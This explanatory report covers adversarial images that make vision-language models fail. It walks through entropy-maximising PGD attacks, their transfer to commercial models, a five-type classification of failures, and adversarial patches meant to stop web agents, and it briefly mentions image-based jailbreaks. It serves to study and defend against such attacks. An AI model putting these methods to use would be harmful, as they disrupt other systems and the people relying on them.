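# How vision-language models fail under adversarial images: blindness, language switching, collapse and delusional output

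## How a vision-language model reads an image, and what an adversarial image changes

A vision-language model (VLM) takes an image and text as input and writes text in reply, such as a caption or an answer to a question. Some papers call it a "multimodal large language model" or "LVLM". An adversarial image is one whose pixels someone has altered, using an optimisation procedure, to make a model fail. In *Adversarial Confusion Attack*, Hoscilowicz and Janicki (2025) sorted the failures they observed into five types: a model may write that it cannot see any image, switch to a script nobody asked for, repeat itself, describe objects that are not there, or get the general kind of image right but the content wrong. The model produces all five through the same process that produces a correct caption.

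### From pixels to visual tokens

Most current VLMs have an image encoder, a language model and some mechanism that connects them (Vo, 2026, *From Pixels to Prompts*). LLaVA-1.5, one of the four open models that Hoscilowicz and Janicki attacked, is simple enough to follow by hand. Liu, Li and colleagues built it largely from existing parts (2023, *Improved Baselines with Visual Instruction Tuning*).

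LLaVA-1.5 works on a square image of 336 by 336 pixels, and each pixel is three numbers, for red, green and blue. The encoder cuts the image into a 24 by 24 grid of 576 patches, each 14 by 14 pixels. It turns the 588 numbers in each patch into a vector (a list of numbers that represents the patch's content), then passes all the vectors through a stack of layers where information from each patch can reach every other. By the end, the vector for a patch of blue sky can include information about the aeroplane next to it.

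The encoder's output is 576 vectors of 1,024 numbers each. A language model cannot use these directly, because its word vectors have a different length. So a small network called the projection converts each one into a visual token, which is a vector in the same format as a word vector. In the version that *X-LLaVA* (2024) describes, each visual token has 5,120 numbers. The projection in the original LLaVA, presented in *Visual Instruction Tuning* (2023), was a single matrix multiplication. Liu and colleagues replaced it with a two-layer network and got better results.

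Other models process images differently. According to *Dynamic Token Merging for Efficient Vision-Language Models* (2026), Gemma 3 takes a larger image of 896 by 896 pixels, gets 4,096 patches from it and averages them down to 256 visual tokens, so each token represents a square of 56 by 56 pixels. Qwen3-VL, another of the attacked models, merges each block of two by two patch vectors into one token. It also takes features from three depths of the encoder and adds them inside the first three layers of the language model, according to the *Qwen3-VL Technical Report* (2025). *Inference Optimal VLMs Need Fewer Visual Tokens and More Parameters* (2024) notes that a few designs, such as Flamingo and CogVLM, feed visual information directly into the language model instead of adding tokens to the prompt. The description that follows applies to the LLaVA and Qwen models but may not apply to every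 commercial system, since companies rarely publish their designs.

### From visual tokens to a sentence

The language model receives the visual tokens and the words of the prompt in one long sequence. *A failure of Imagination* (2026), summarizing the architecture of Qwen2.5-VL, says that patch vectors sit in the context just as word vectors do. Nothing in this design tests whether the image is usable. A holiday photo, grey static and an adversarial pattern all become the same number of vectors, and the language model generates text from them. If it replies that there is no image, that reply is also generated text, not an error message from a component that checks for images.

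Each position in the sequence can draw only on the positions before it. In the usual layout, which *Towards Understanding Multimodal Fine-Tuning* (2026) sets out, the image comes first and the text after it, so the last position of the prompt can draw on everything. From the vector at that position the model computes one score, called a logit, for every token in its vocabulary. (A token is a word or a piece of a word. Aboulalaâ (2026), in *The Probabilistic Structure of Large Language Models*, puts the usual vocabulary at the order of ten thousand to a hundred thousand.) The softmax function turns the scores into probabilities:

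$$p_v = \frac{\exp(z_v/T)}{\sum_u \exp(z_u/T)}$$

Here $z_v$ is the score of token $v$, the sum runs over the whole vocabulary, and $T$ is the temperature, a setting that is 1 by default. The result is the next-token distribution.

A decoding rule then picks one token. Greedy decoding takes the most probable one. Sampling draws at random, in proportion to the probabilities, and temperature controls how often it draws less probable tokens. *The Token Not Taken* (2026) uses a toy vocabulary of four tokens with scores 2.5, 1.35, 1.0 and −1.0. At $T = 1$ the formula gives them probabilities of about 0.64, 0.20, 0.14 and 0.02. Halving the temperature raises the first token's probability to 0.87, and doubling it lowers that probability to 0.45. The order of the four never changes, so greedy decoding picks the same token at all three temperatures. Two common variants of sampling remove the least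 probable tokens before the draw. Top-k keeps the k most probable tokens, and top-p keeps the smallest set whose probabilities add up to at least p.

The model appends the chosen token to the sequence, computes a new distribution, and repeats the process until the chosen token is a special end-of-sequence token or it reaches the operator's length limit. Wang, Xu and colleagues (2026) point out in *Beyond Tokens*, a survey of decoding methods, that always taking the most probable continuation often produces repetitive, unnatural text. This happens without any attacker, so when an attacked model starts to loop, the attack may not be the cause.

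Because every chosen token goes back in as input, an early mistake can outlive its cause. He, Tian and colleagues (2025), in *High-Entropy Tokens as Multimodal Failure Points in Vision-Language Models*, tested this on three open models. They let an adversarial image produce the beginning of a caption, froze that text, and then swapped the image for the clean original, for a white square or for nothing at all. The rate of harmful content fell, most of all for LLaVA, but even with no image it stayed above the level for clean captions. Part of the damage was by then in the words. (He and colleagues used greedy decoding on both the clean and the attacked image, which is a sensible choice: a difference between the two captions then cannot come from the luck of the draw.)

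A model's probabilities measure how typical a text is, not whether it is true. Aboulalaâ points out that training rewards a model for giving high probability to text that people wrote, and that no term in the training objective refers to the world. A VLM gets extra training on pairs of images and text, which ties its captions to pictures in practice, but a fluent caption of the wrong scene can still have a high probability.

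### Entropy

How spread out is a next-token distribution? The standard measure is Shannon entropy:

$$H(p) = -\sum_v p_v \ln p_v$$

Entropy is measured in nats when it is calculated with the natural logarithm. Suppose one token has probability 0.97 and three others have 0.01 each. The first contributes about 0.03 nats and the other three about 0.14 together, so the entropy is about 0.17 nats, which is low because one token is much more likely than the rest. If 50 tokens are equally likely, the entropy is ln 50, or about 3.91 nats, which is the maximum for any distribution over 50 tokens.

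Later sections also use perplexity, which is the exponential of the average negative log-probability that a model gives to the tokens of a text. If the model gives every token a probability of 1/50, the text has a perplexity of 50.

The attack of Hoscilowicz and Janicki works by raising entropy, but higher entropy does not by itself guarantee a different answer, let alone a particular kind of wrong one. In the toy vocabulary above, entropy rises from 0.48 nats at the low temperature to 0.96 and then 1.24 at the high one, while the most probable token stays the same. Entropy also includes uncertainty about wording as well as content. A model that splits its probability evenly between opening with "The" and opening with "This" has an entropy of ln 2, about 0.69 nats, even if both openings lead to the same correct description. Each entropy value applies to a single step, so a caption of forty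 tokens has forty entropies, which can differ widely.

### What the attacker may change

To a computer, an image is a list of numbers, here on a scale from 0 to 1. The attacker adds a small positive or negative number to each, and the perturbation budget ε is the most any one value may change. Ordinary image files store each colour value as a whole number from 0 to 255, so on that scale a budget of ε allows a change of up to 255 × ε.

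| Budget ε | Largest change, in steps out of 255 | Where a mid-grey value of 128 can end up |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 2.55 | 126 to 130 |
| 8/255 (about 0.03) | 8 | 120 to 136 |
| 16/255 (about 0.06) | 16 | 112 to 144 |
| 1.0 | 255 | 0 to 255 |

Hoscilowicz and Janicki describe their perturbations as imperceptible at a limit of 0.01. He et al. used 8/255, a common choice in this literature. A limit of 1.0 is no constraint, so the attacker can replace the whole picture, and the result can look like coloured noise. Images made at either 0.01 or 1.0 are called "adversarial images", but a person would mistake only the 0.01 image for the original.

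Changes of two or three steps out of 255 matter mostly because an image contains so many numbers to change. An image of 448 by 448 pixels, the size in the main experiments of Hoscilowicz and Janicki, has 602,112 of them. If the attacker knows whether raising or lowering each number makes things worse for the model, the effects of all 602,112 changes add up. Random noise of the same strength gets about half the directions wrong, so the effects mostly cancel. Consistent with this, the four attacked models had about the same entropy with random noise as with the clean image, apart from a modest rise for Qwen3-VL at the unlimited budget.

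The directions come from the gradient, which says how fast some chosen quantity $L$ changes as each pixel value changes. Training uses gradients to adjust the model's weights. An attacker leaves the weights alone and follows the gradient all the way back through the language model, the projection and the encoder to the pixels. The standard procedure is projected gradient descent (PGD). Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, write it as

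$$x^{t+1} = \Pi_{x+\mathcal{S}}\left(x^t + \alpha\,\mathrm{sgn}\left(\nabla_x L(\theta, x, y)\right)\right)$$

The attack moves every pixel value in the current image $x^t$ by a small step $\alpha$ in whichever direction increases $L$, pulls back any value that is now further than ε from the original, and then repeats the process. The projection $\Pi$ does the pulling back (it is unrelated to the projection inside the VLM), and $\mathcal{S}$ is the set of changes the budget allows. The model's fixed weights are $\theta$, and $y$ is the correct answer, which some attacks do not need. An older method takes a single step of full size ε, which is quicker but weaker.

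Mądry and colleagues also tested whether the starting point of the search matters by restarting PGD from 100,000 random points around each of a handful of test images. The runs ended at very similar values of $L$. From this they conjectured that no other method relying on gradients alone would do much better. Their networks were small image classifiers, though, so the same may not hold for a VLM with billions of weights.

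### With and without access to the model

Computing that gradient requires the model's weights. Attackers can get the weights of open models such as LLaVA and Qwen-VL, which gives them white-box access. With commercial models behind an interface, they have only black-box access, meaning they can send inputs and see outputs but can't see the weights.

An attacker who doesn't have the target's weights has two options. The first is to query the target many times with slightly different images and estimate the gradient from the replies. The second is to make the image on open models, called surrogates, and hope that it also disturbs the target. If it does, the image transfers. Zhao, Pang and colleagues (2023), in *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness of Large Vision-Language Models*, observed that transfer depends heavily on how similar the surrogate and target are. The image encoder seems to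 be an important part of that similarity. The attack in *Mirage in the Eyes* (2025) transferred better between models whose encoders had the same architecture. But the encoder is not the only factor, since He and colleagues got a reasonable degree of transfer at 8/255 between three VLMs with different encoders.

For a long time, adversarial images transferred poorly to commercial models at small perturbation budgets, but this is no longer true of at least one kind of attack. In *One Attack to Fool Them All*, Nie, Zhang and colleagues (2026) made images on open encoders and tested them on six commercial models, including GPT-5.4, Claude 4.6 and Gemini 3.1. On average, 47.7% of the images succeeded at 8/255, 67.3% at 12/255 and 81.4% at 16/255. An image succeeded if the model's description of it resembled the model's description of a different picture chosen by the attacker. Another language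 model judged the resemblance.

Hoscilowicz and Janicki had much less success. At a budget of 0.01, none of their images disturbed the commercial models they tried, and some of those models malfunctioned only when the budget was unlimited. This doesn't conflict with the results of Nie and colleagues, whose smallest budget was about three times as large, who used far more elaborate optimisation than basic PGD, and who were trying to make the model do something else. Nie and colleagues did not test whether a subtle image could also make a commercial model malfunction, but their numbers make it plausible.

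### What the attacker wants

Zhao and colleagues' study is an early attempt to make large VLMs give a wrong answer chosen by the attacker. In one example, the picture shows an avocado-shaped armchair, and the attacker wants the model to caption it as a hand-drawn Porsche. After the attack, BLIP-2, an earlier VLM, captioned it as a pencil drawing of a sports car. Nie and colleagues' images belong to the same line of work. In these attacks, the form of the failure is explained by the attacker's choice of output.

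Another aim is to use the image to jailbreak the model, which means getting it to write something its developers trained it to refuse, such as instructions for a crime. The model may still work normally in every other respect, which the attacker needs.

The attacks that matter here aim only to make the model malfunction, so the attacker does not care what it writes as long as the output is useless. Hoscilowicz and Janicki suggest putting adversarial images on websites to stop AI agents from operating there. A false description works as well as gibberish for that purpose.

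An attack can have effects it wasn't designed to produce. He and colleagues set out only to spoil captions by raising entropy at selected words, but 20% to 32% of the attacked captions contained harmful content, according to an automated judge. An attack that only raises entropy doesn't target a particular sentence, language or object, so whether the output is a denial of seeing anything or a description of a street that isn't there depends on the model, the image and the prompt.

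## The entropy attack behind the classification

The five failure types come from a six-page paper by Hoscilowicz and Janicki that is mainly about a method they call the adversarial confusion attack. They wanted to show that a single image can make several VLMs malfunction at once, and in the discussion near the end they listed the kinds of malfunction they saw. They released a preprint in November 2025 and presented a revised version in April 2026 at ESANN, a European conference on neural networks.

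### How the attack works

The attack starts from a screenshot of the BBC homepage, resized to 448 by 448 pixels, and searches for one set of pixel changes δ that makes all the attacked models uncertain:

$$\max_{\|\delta\|_\infty \le \varepsilon}\ \frac{1}{J}\sum_{j=1}^{J} H\big(p_j(x_\delta, t)\big)$$

Here $J$ is the number of models, $x_\delta$ is the altered screenshot, $t$ is a fixed text prompt, $p_j$ is the next-token distribution of model $j$, and $H$ is its entropy. The condition under "max" is the perturbation budget.

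In each round, every model preprocesses the altered image in its own way and scores the possible first tokens of its answer. The attack keeps each model's 50 highest scores, turns them into probabilities and calculates their entropy. It averages the entropies over the models and uses the gradient of that average to adjust the pixels. After 50 rounds, it returns the image from the round with the highest average.

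Hoscilowicz and Janicki used four small open models from two families. LLaVA-1.5 and LLaVA-1.6 have about 7 billion weights each, Qwen2.5-VL has about 3 billion, and Qwen3-VL has about 2 billion.

The attack uses only the top 50 scores from a vocabulary of tens of thousands of tokens. Optimisation became unstable with the whole vocabulary, and the images transferred less well with only the top five. Using a fixed number also puts models with different vocabularies on the same scale.

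The objective covers only the first token of the answer, so the attack could in principle achieve high entropy just by making the model uncertain between harmless ways to open a sentence. In practice the damage can spread well beyond the first token, because the model uses the same corrupted visual tokens at every later step. The attack doesn't optimise for this later damage, and the entropy that Hoscilowicz and Janicki report doesn't measure it.

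They print the update rule as

$$\delta \leftarrow \Pi_{\|\cdot\|_\infty\le\varepsilon}\big(\delta + \eta\,(M \odot \nabla_\delta L)\big)$$

where η is the learning rate, which sets the size of the steps. They define $L$ as the negative of the entropy objective, so the rule as printed would lower entropy, although their stated aim is to raise it. Entropy did go up in their results, so this is almost certainly a slip in the write-up and not in the code. The printed rule also has no sign function, unlike the one that Mądry and colleagues use. If that part is accurate, pixels with large gradients move further in each round than pixels with small ones.

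The mask $M$ is 1 for every pixel the attack may change and 0 for the rest. It is 1 everywhere in the full-image version, but only inside a central square of 128 by 128 pixels, about 8% of the screenshot, in the patch version. Hoscilowicz and Janicki call the patch version an "Adversarial CAPTCHA", after the puzzles that websites use to tell people from bots.

### The Effective Confusion Ratio

To measure success, Hoscilowicz and Janicki compare the entropy under attack with two baselines, the clean screenshot and the screenshot with uniform random noise of the same maximum strength. The Effective Confusion Ratio (ECR) divides by whichever baseline is higher:

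$$\mathrm{ECR} = \frac{H_{\text{attack}}}{\max(H_{\text{clean}},\, H_{\text{noise}})}$$

The three $H$ values are the model's entropies for the attacked, clean and noisy screenshots. A ratio of 1 means the attack did no better than random noise or no change at all. The noise baseline is useful because it shows whether the carefully chosen pixel changes mattered or any disturbance would have had the same effect.

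The ratio has a ceiling, though. Entropy over 50 tokens cannot pass ln 50, or 3.91 nats, and Hoscilowicz and Janicki put the entropy for the clean image below 0.6 on every model. If a model's baseline is exactly 0.6, its ratio cannot go above about 6.5. The highest ratio in the paper is 6.84, for Qwen3-VL, so that model's baseline must have been 0.57 or lower. (This assumes natural logarithms. The ratio itself is the same for any base, but the ceiling in nats and the figure of 0.6 are only comparable if both use the same one.)

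The ratio also depends heavily on how confident the model was before the attack. Suppose an attack brings two models to an entropy of 1.5 nats, and one started at 0.5 while the other started at 0.1. The first gets a ratio of 3 and the second a ratio of 15, although both are now equally uncertain. So the ECR is reasonable for comparing two attacks on the same model, but it is little help in judging which of two models an attack confused more. That comparison needs absolute entropies, which Hoscilowicz and Janicki don't give.

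Their figure of 0.6 gives a rough upper bound on average entropy. For a mean ratio of 5.08, the best in the paper, the average is at most about 3.05 nats, equivalent to 21 equally likely tokens. A ratio of 2.30 gives at most 1.38 nats, or four equally likely tokens, and a ratio of 1.65 gives at most 0.99 nats, or fewer than three.

### Results on the open models

The table shows the mean ECR over the four models for each setting. For "Attacked models", Hoscilowicz and Janicki measured the entropy on the same models whose gradients they used in the attack. For "Held-out model", they made the image on two models of one family and tested it on a model of the other. For example, the image they tested on Qwen3-VL came from the two LLaVA models.

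| Setting | Learning rate 0.5 | Learning rate 0.05 | Learning rate 0.005 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full image, attacked models, ε = 1.0 | 3.27 | 4.84 | 5.08 |
| Full image, attacked models, ε = 0.01 | 1.24 | 1.93 | 2.30 |
| Full image, held-out model, ε = 1.0 | 1.65 | 1.38 | 1.14 |
| Full image, held-out model, ε = 0.01 | 1.09 | 1.13 | 1.10 |
| 128 × 128 patch, attacked models, ε = 1.0 | 1.94 | 1.70 | 1.32 |

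With white-box access, the attack's best setting more than doubles the entropy on average, even at 0.01, where a person would see no difference. The effect varies by model, with Qwen3-VL reaching 3.15 in that setting and LLaVA-1.6 only 1.28.

Transfer is much weaker. The best mean ratio is 1.65, with individual models ranging from 2.08 for LLaVA-1.5 to 1.03 for LLaVA-1.6, which the image hardly affected. Three of the 24 held-out ratios, all for Qwen2.5-VL, are slightly below 1, so the attack did no better than its baselines in those cases. At the small budget, the mean ratios are around 1.1. The baseline is below 0.6 nats, so entropy barely rises, by less than 0.08 nats.

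On the attacked models at ε = 1.0, the smallest learning rates give the highest entropy, but on held-out models the largest do. A plausible explanation is that small steps let the search overfit to details of the attacked models that other models don't share. Hoscilowicz and Janicki don't test this.

All of these numbers appear to come from a single screenshot. Hoscilowicz and Janicki write that they saw no substantial differences on other websites, but they give no figures for those sites and don't report how much the results varied over repeated runs. Chance could easily explain the gap between 1.09 and 1.13, but probably not the one between 5.08 and 1.65.

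The best mean ratio for the patch is 3.05 in the preprint and 1.94 in the ESANN version of the paper. The two versions use different patch sizes, so the numbers aren't directly comparable, and it helps to name the version when quoting either. Even the ESANN mean overstates the effect on LLaVA-1.6, whose ratio never exceeds 1.17 with a patch in that version.

The preprint and the ESANN version name different base images, yet their tables for the full-image attack and for transfer are identical, with all 48 ratios agreeing to two decimal places. A different starting image would have changed at least some of them. Most likely both versions report the same runs, and one of the two descriptions of the image is wrong or incomplete.

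### Results on commercial models

Hoscilowicz and Janicki also submitted their full-image attacks to seven commercial models through LMSYS Arena, a public website for chatting with and comparing models. The prompt was "Describe this image." They couldn't measure entropy there, so they sorted the replies by hand into three groups. They counted an attack as successful if the model gave a coherent description that clearly had nothing to do with the picture. The second group was safety refusals, and the third, "no effect", covered replies that correctly called the picture noise or described the website.

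| Model | ε = 1.0, rate 0.5 | ε = 1.0, rate 0.05 | ε = 1.0, rate 0.01 | ε = 0.01, all rates |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | no effect | false description | false description | no effect |
| GPT-o3 | no effect | false description | no effect | no effect |
| GPT-4o | no effect | false description | false description | no effect |
| Nova Pro | no effect | false description | no effect | no effect |
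| Grok 4 | no effect | refusal | refusal | no effect |
| Gemini 2.5 | no effect | no effect | no effect | no effect |
| Gemini 3.0 | no effect | no effect | no effect | no effect |

Of the 21 combinations at the unlimited budget, six produced a false description, two produced a refusal and 13 had no effect. All three OpenAI models failed at least once, and neither Gemini model did. The abstract's claim that the attack transfers to proprietary models is true only for some models, at some learning rates, and when the image does not have to resemble the original.

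The open-model results don't predict this pattern. A learning rate of 0.5 transferred best to held-out open models but had no effect on any commercial model. (The lowest rate is 0.01 here and 0.005 in the ECR table, so those two columns can't be compared exactly.) Perhaps a held-out model's ECR is a poor guide to whether another model will misdescribe an image. Or there may be too few trials to show a pattern, since each cell in the table may rest on one reply, and a model that samples its answers can reply differently to the same image.

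A bigger problem is that Hoscilowicz and Janicki report no random-noise control for the commercial models. At ε = 1.0 the adversarial image is visible noise. GPT-5.1 may have described a soccer match because of the specific pattern the attack found, or it may sometimes describe a scene when given any noisy image and asked for a description, since the prompt implies that there is something to describe. Submitting plain random noise to the same models with the same prompt and counting the false descriptions would help separate the two explanations. Hoscilowicz and Janicki built this comparison into the ECR for the open models, and running it on the commercial models would have taken little extra work.

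Their table does contain a partial substitute. The image made at learning rate 0.5 also had an unlimited budget, and all seven models handled it correctly. If heavy disturbance alone were enough to make GPT-4o invent a scene, this image should have had a fair chance of doing so. But the "no effect" label covers two different replies, and Hoscilowicz and Janicki don't say which one the models gave. If the models called the image noise, they can recognise noise, and the other images had some further effect. If they described the BBC homepage, it was still visible, and we learn nothing from the image about how they respond to noise.

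The commercial results show that GPT-5.1, GPT-o3, GPT-4o and Nova Pro can each give a false description of an image from this attack, but not how much of the error is due to the attack.

### Earlier and later entropy attacks

The idea of maximising a VLM's entropy is older than the confusion attack, which Hoscilowicz and Janicki present as a new class of threat. Liu, Wang and colleagues published an attack called MIE, for "maximizing information entropy", in 2024. As He and colleagues describe it, MIE raises the entropy of three things at every step of the caption. It targets the output scores, as the confusion attack does, as well as the attention weights, which determine how much each position draws on the others, and the hidden states, which are vectors inside the network. Hoscilowicz and Janicki do not cite MIE. They add the use of several models at once, the patch, the tests on commercial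 systems and the list of failure types.

He and colleagues re-ran MIE on 1,000 photographs with a budget of 8/255 and 300 rounds of optimisation. They also measured how often the caption was wrong, which Hoscilowicz and Janicki did not, by having another language model compare the captions before and after the attack. MIE made 94% to 95% of captions wrong on all three open models. This is strong evidence that an entropy attack with full access to the model does more than make its first word uncertain, although MIE targets every word and the confusion attack targets only one.

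Ordinary PGD, however, spoiled 89% to 91% in the same test, so entropy is not the only effective target. The two methods differed more in the kind of wrong captions they produced. About 1% of the captions after ordinary PGD contained harmful content, compared with 11% to 19% after MIE. The attacker's choice of what to optimise can apparently affect how a model fails, even when the attacker isn't aiming for a particular output.

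The results of He and colleagues also raise doubt about whether the first token is a good target. They found that an attack does most of its damage at the 20% of positions where the model was least certain before the attack, and that positions where it was confident seldom changed. In the study by Hoscilowicz and Janicki, the first token of a description has an entropy below 0.6 nats, so it may not be among the sensitive positions. If it isn't, an attack with the same budget could do more damage by targeting later words.

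MIE also transferred poorly to other models. He et al. measured damage as the drop in CIDEr, which scores how closely a caption's wording matches reference captions and gives more weight to distinctive phrases. MIE lowered the score by about 0.9 on the model used to make the images, but by only 0.23 to 0.32 on other models. By contrast, X-Transfer, an attack that targets the widely used image encoder CLIP rather than entropy, lowered the score by 0.73 to 0.81 on models other than its source.

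This suggests that the confusion attack transfers poorly partly because of what it maximises. Hoscilowicz and Janicki blame the simplicity of PGD and propose better optimisers, but they also mention attacking a model's internal features as a possible next step. Earlier work had already tried this. *Break the Visual Perception* (2024), for example, targets the encoded visual tokens directly. An image that corrupts those tokens doesn't depend on how one language model responds to them, which may be why such attacks transfer better to models with similar encoders.

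No other group appears to have published a replication of the confusion attack by October 2026. The closest follow-up, by He and colleagues, was last revised in May 2026 and does not cite Hoscilowicz and Janicki. The ratios and the table of commercial models therefore rest on one team's measurements.

### A patch to stop web agents

Hoscilowicz and Janicki intend the attack as a defence. A website owner who doesn't want AI agents to operate the site could place an adversarial patch on the page. People would see a square of coloured noise and ignore it, while an agent that works from screenshots would malfunction. Hoscilowicz and Janicki justify the unlimited budget on the grounds that the noise doesn't need to be invisible for this purpose. A refusal like Grok 4's would also work, since an agent can't use a page it refuses to look at.

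*Next-Gen CAPTCHAs* (Liu, Luo and colleagues, 2026) reports that recent models such as Gemini 3 Pro and GPT-5.2, at their high reasoning settings, solve some complex logic puzzles up to 90% of the time, so puzzles that used to keep bots out no longer do.

But the experiments don't test the patch as a website owner would use it. The owner doesn't know which model a visiting agent runs on, so the patch has to transfer to models it wasn't made with. Hoscilowicz and Janicki tested patches only on the four models used to make them, and tested transfer only with full-image attacks. Transfer cut the best full-image ratio from 5.08 to 1.65. Since a patch's ratio is only 1.94 before transfer, little of its effect may remain on an unknown model.

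Hoscilowicz and Janicki also tested no agents. A model that misdescribes a screenshot might still find the right button, particularly when the patch covers 8% of the page and the button is outside it. An agent that reads the page's code and never takes a screenshot wouldn't encounter the patch. They list as open problems whether the effect survives image compression, rendering in a browser, and small shifts or changes of scale, and what happens over a task with many steps.

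*DualMirage*, which appeared at CVPR 2026, a major computer-vision conference, is a more developed design that combines two kinds of illusion in a CAPTCHA. The first is a figure, such as a row of digits, formed only by breaks in a pattern of stripes. People see the outline easily, but VLMs have trouble with it. The second is an invisible adversarial perturbation that misleads the image encoder, causing the model to give a characteristic wrong answer that identifies it as an agent. People solved the puzzles 95.8% of the time on average, and the CAPTCHA blocked up to 100% of agents in tests on five models.

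In the digit puzzles, the stripes blocked the models and the adversarial perturbations had limited effect, according to the supplement to *DualMirage*. The models often output random numbers instead of indicating that they couldn't read any. The perturbations mainly serve to identify agents, which they did in 58.8% of cases with white-box access but only 21.9% without it. Each attack takes one to five hours on two high-end graphics processors, so a site would have to prepare its images in advance.

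An agent's operator can also respond with defences. He et al. tested two existing ones against MIE. One adjusts the model's prompt for each input while the model is running, and the other changes how the model selects tokens. On average across the three models, the first reduced the share of spoiled captions from 94% to 76%, and the second to 68%. Most captions were still spoiled, but these images were made with full access to the model, which a website owner wouldn't have.

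## The five failure types and how to assign them

Hoscilowicz and Janicki define all five types in one sentence of their discussion. In substance, the definitions are:

| Type | Name in the paper | What the model does |
|---|---|---|
| Blindness | Blindness | Says that it cannot view or process the image |
| Subtle error | Subtle | Gets the general domain of the image right, but writes something wrong or uninformative about it |
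| Language switching | Language Switch | Shifts to a non-English script without being prompted to |
| Delusional output | Delusional | Confidently describes objects that don't exist |
| Collapse | Collapse | Loses all coherence and falls into repetition loops |

The paper gives no counts for each failure type and no rule for outputs that fit two types, and it doesn't mention a second person checking the labels. These omissions weaken its claims about frequency. For example, its statement that patches "predominantly" caused blindness and subtle errors could mean 55% of the outputs or 95%.

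The definition of language switching requires a change of script, so it excludes a model that answers an English prompt in French, because the two languages share a script. It makes more sense to count any language or script the user didn't ask for.

The five failure types in this report are kinds of output. Other papers use similar terms for different things. For example, *Revealing Interpretable Failure Modes of VLMs* (Chaudhary, Jain and colleagues, 2026) uses "failure mode" to mean a combination of conditions in the scene, such as bad weather and a nearby pedestrian, under which a model consistently goes wrong.

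### Why one output can have two labels

An output can have more than one label because most of the labels depend on different features of it. Blindness depends on what the model claims about its access to the image, language switching on the language it uses, and collapse on whether the text makes sense. Delusional output and subtle error both depend on whether the text is true of the picture, so an output can have only one of these two labels. For example, a description of a non-existent dog in fluent Chinese is both language switching and delusional output, while a statement in Chinese that the model can't see an image is both language switching and blindness.

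von Recum, Schnabl and colleagues (2024), in *Cannot or Should Not?*, ran into the same problem when they classified refusals by language models. If someone asks a text-only model for a graphic image, the model has two reasons to refuse, since it can't make images and its content policy forbids this one. They concluded that no intuitive set of categories could be both exhaustive and mutually exclusive, and let annotators give a refusal several labels. In their set of 8,650 examples, 72.4% ended up with one label and 25.5% with two.

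One compromise is to choose a main label and record the others next to it. The survey *Adversarial Attacks on Multimodal Large Language Models* (2026) similarly assigns each attack a primary objective while noting its secondary effects.

### An order of tests

Choosing a main label consistently requires a fixed order. The one below is a proposal. Hoscilowicz and Janicki didn't use it, and nobody has yet tested it on a large set of outputs.

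1. Is the text coherent? If not, the label is collapse.
2. Is it in the expected language? If not, the label is language switching. Translate the text and continue, in case a second label applies.
3. Does the model claim that it can't see or process the image? If so, the label is blindness.
4. Does it refuse on safety grounds? If so, the output is a refusal, which is not one of the five types.
5. Is the text correct and informative about the picture actually shown? If so, there is no failure.
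6. Is it right about the kind of picture but wrong or empty in its content? If so, the label is subtle error. If not, it is delusional output.

Coherence comes first because the later questions only make sense for text that means something. Truth comes last because checking it is the only step that requires looking at the image. The order affects the counts, so researchers should report it along with them. For example, a Chinese phrase repeated forty times counts as collapse here, but would count as language switching if the language question came first.

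These tests can't detect a model that ignores the image, because such a model can still guess correctly. Detecting it requires a comparison run without the image.

### Labelling the published outputs

A reply such as "I can't see any image" is coherent and in English, so its label is blindness. The ESANN version of the paper prints six other outputs, all for images with an unlimited budget. The table compares the mark Hoscilowicz and Janicki gave each output with the label that follows from the tests.

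| Model | Output, shortened | Mark in the paper | Label from the tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | A dramatic moment from a soccer match | Hallucination | Delusional output |
| GPT-o3 | An educational display, "Cell factory" | Hallucination | Delusional output |
| LLaVA-1.5 | A person in a black shirt | Hallucination | Delusional output |
| Qwen2.5-VL | "Oh, Pluto! (4) 11 of 1" | Hallucination | Collapse |
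| Grok 4 | A "jailbreak image" that it can't assist with | Safety refusal | Refusal |
| Gemini 3.0 | "corrupted static or noise" | Attack failed | No failure |

The Pluto output doesn't fit any of the original definitions well. It is incoherent but doesn't repeat itself, and the definition of collapse mentions repetition loops. It probably doesn't loop later either, because Hoscilowicz and Janicki mark shortened examples with an ellipsis, and this one has none. They count it as a hallucination, presumably because Pluto isn't in the picture. But "11 of 1" doesn't describe anything, so it can't be a false description. The simplest solution is to treat repetition as typical of collapse but not required.

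Grok 4 claims to know what the picture is and declines to help, so its reply isn't a claim of blindness, even though it contains the words "I can't", as many such claims do. In von Recum and colleagues' terms, blindness is a "cannot" refusal and Grok 4's reply is a "should not" refusal. Their closest category to blindness is "Modalities", which covers all tasks a model can't do because it lacks the right kind of input or output.

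Gemini 3.0's answer is correct because the image it received was noise, no longer the BBC homepage. This is why the fifth test refers to the picture actually shown. But an agent that receives only noise can't use the page, so an attack can stop agents from using a website without causing any of the five failures.

The label for the "Cell factory" output depends partly on how broad a "kind" of picture is. An educational display is simply false as a description of noise, but it might count as a subtle error for a news homepage, since both are displays of text and pictures. A labeller needs to decide beforehand how closely the output must match, for instance by requiring that the model at least identify the image as a web page.

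The three marks that Hoscilowicz and Janicki use for the commercial models also don't cover every case. They write that these models showed language switching as well as delusional output, but none of the marks clearly fits a correct description in the wrong language or a subtle error.

### Other error schemes

Erol (2026), in *Edge Reliability Gap in Vision-Language Models*, studied two VLMs meant for small devices, a compressed Qwen2.5-VL and the much smaller SmolVLM2. There was no attacker. Erol sorted their mistakes on ordinary photographs into three main categories:

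- Object blindness: the model misses a prominent object, and either names something irrelevant or claims that nothing is visible.
- Semantic drift: the model gets the object right but its colour, number or action wrong.
- Prior bias: the model gives an answer that would be plausible for such scenes in general and doesn't depend on this image.

Semantic drift is close to subtle error. Object blindness is broader than Hoscilowicz and Janicki's blindness, since it also includes descriptions of unrelated objects, many of which they would call delusional. Collapsed text and language switching have no category of their own, so they would mostly go under "other".

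Erol makes the three categories exclusive by labelling each failure with its "most proximal cause", the one fault that, if fixed, would make the answer correct. This works for a red car described as blue, but not for a Chinese description of a soccer match that isn't in the image, because correcting either the language or the content would leave the other wrong.

GPT-4o labeled 100 failures per model on each of two datasets. On a set of questions about images, semantic drift made up 69.4% of SmolVLM2's failures in the three categories and 51.9% of Qwen's. Prior bias made up 4.2% and 20.4%, respectively. The prior bias figures are somewhat suspect because GPT-4o received only the question, the reference answer and the model's answer. Without the image or a second run of the model, it could not determine whether the model had used the image. Erol does not report checking the labels against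 human ones.

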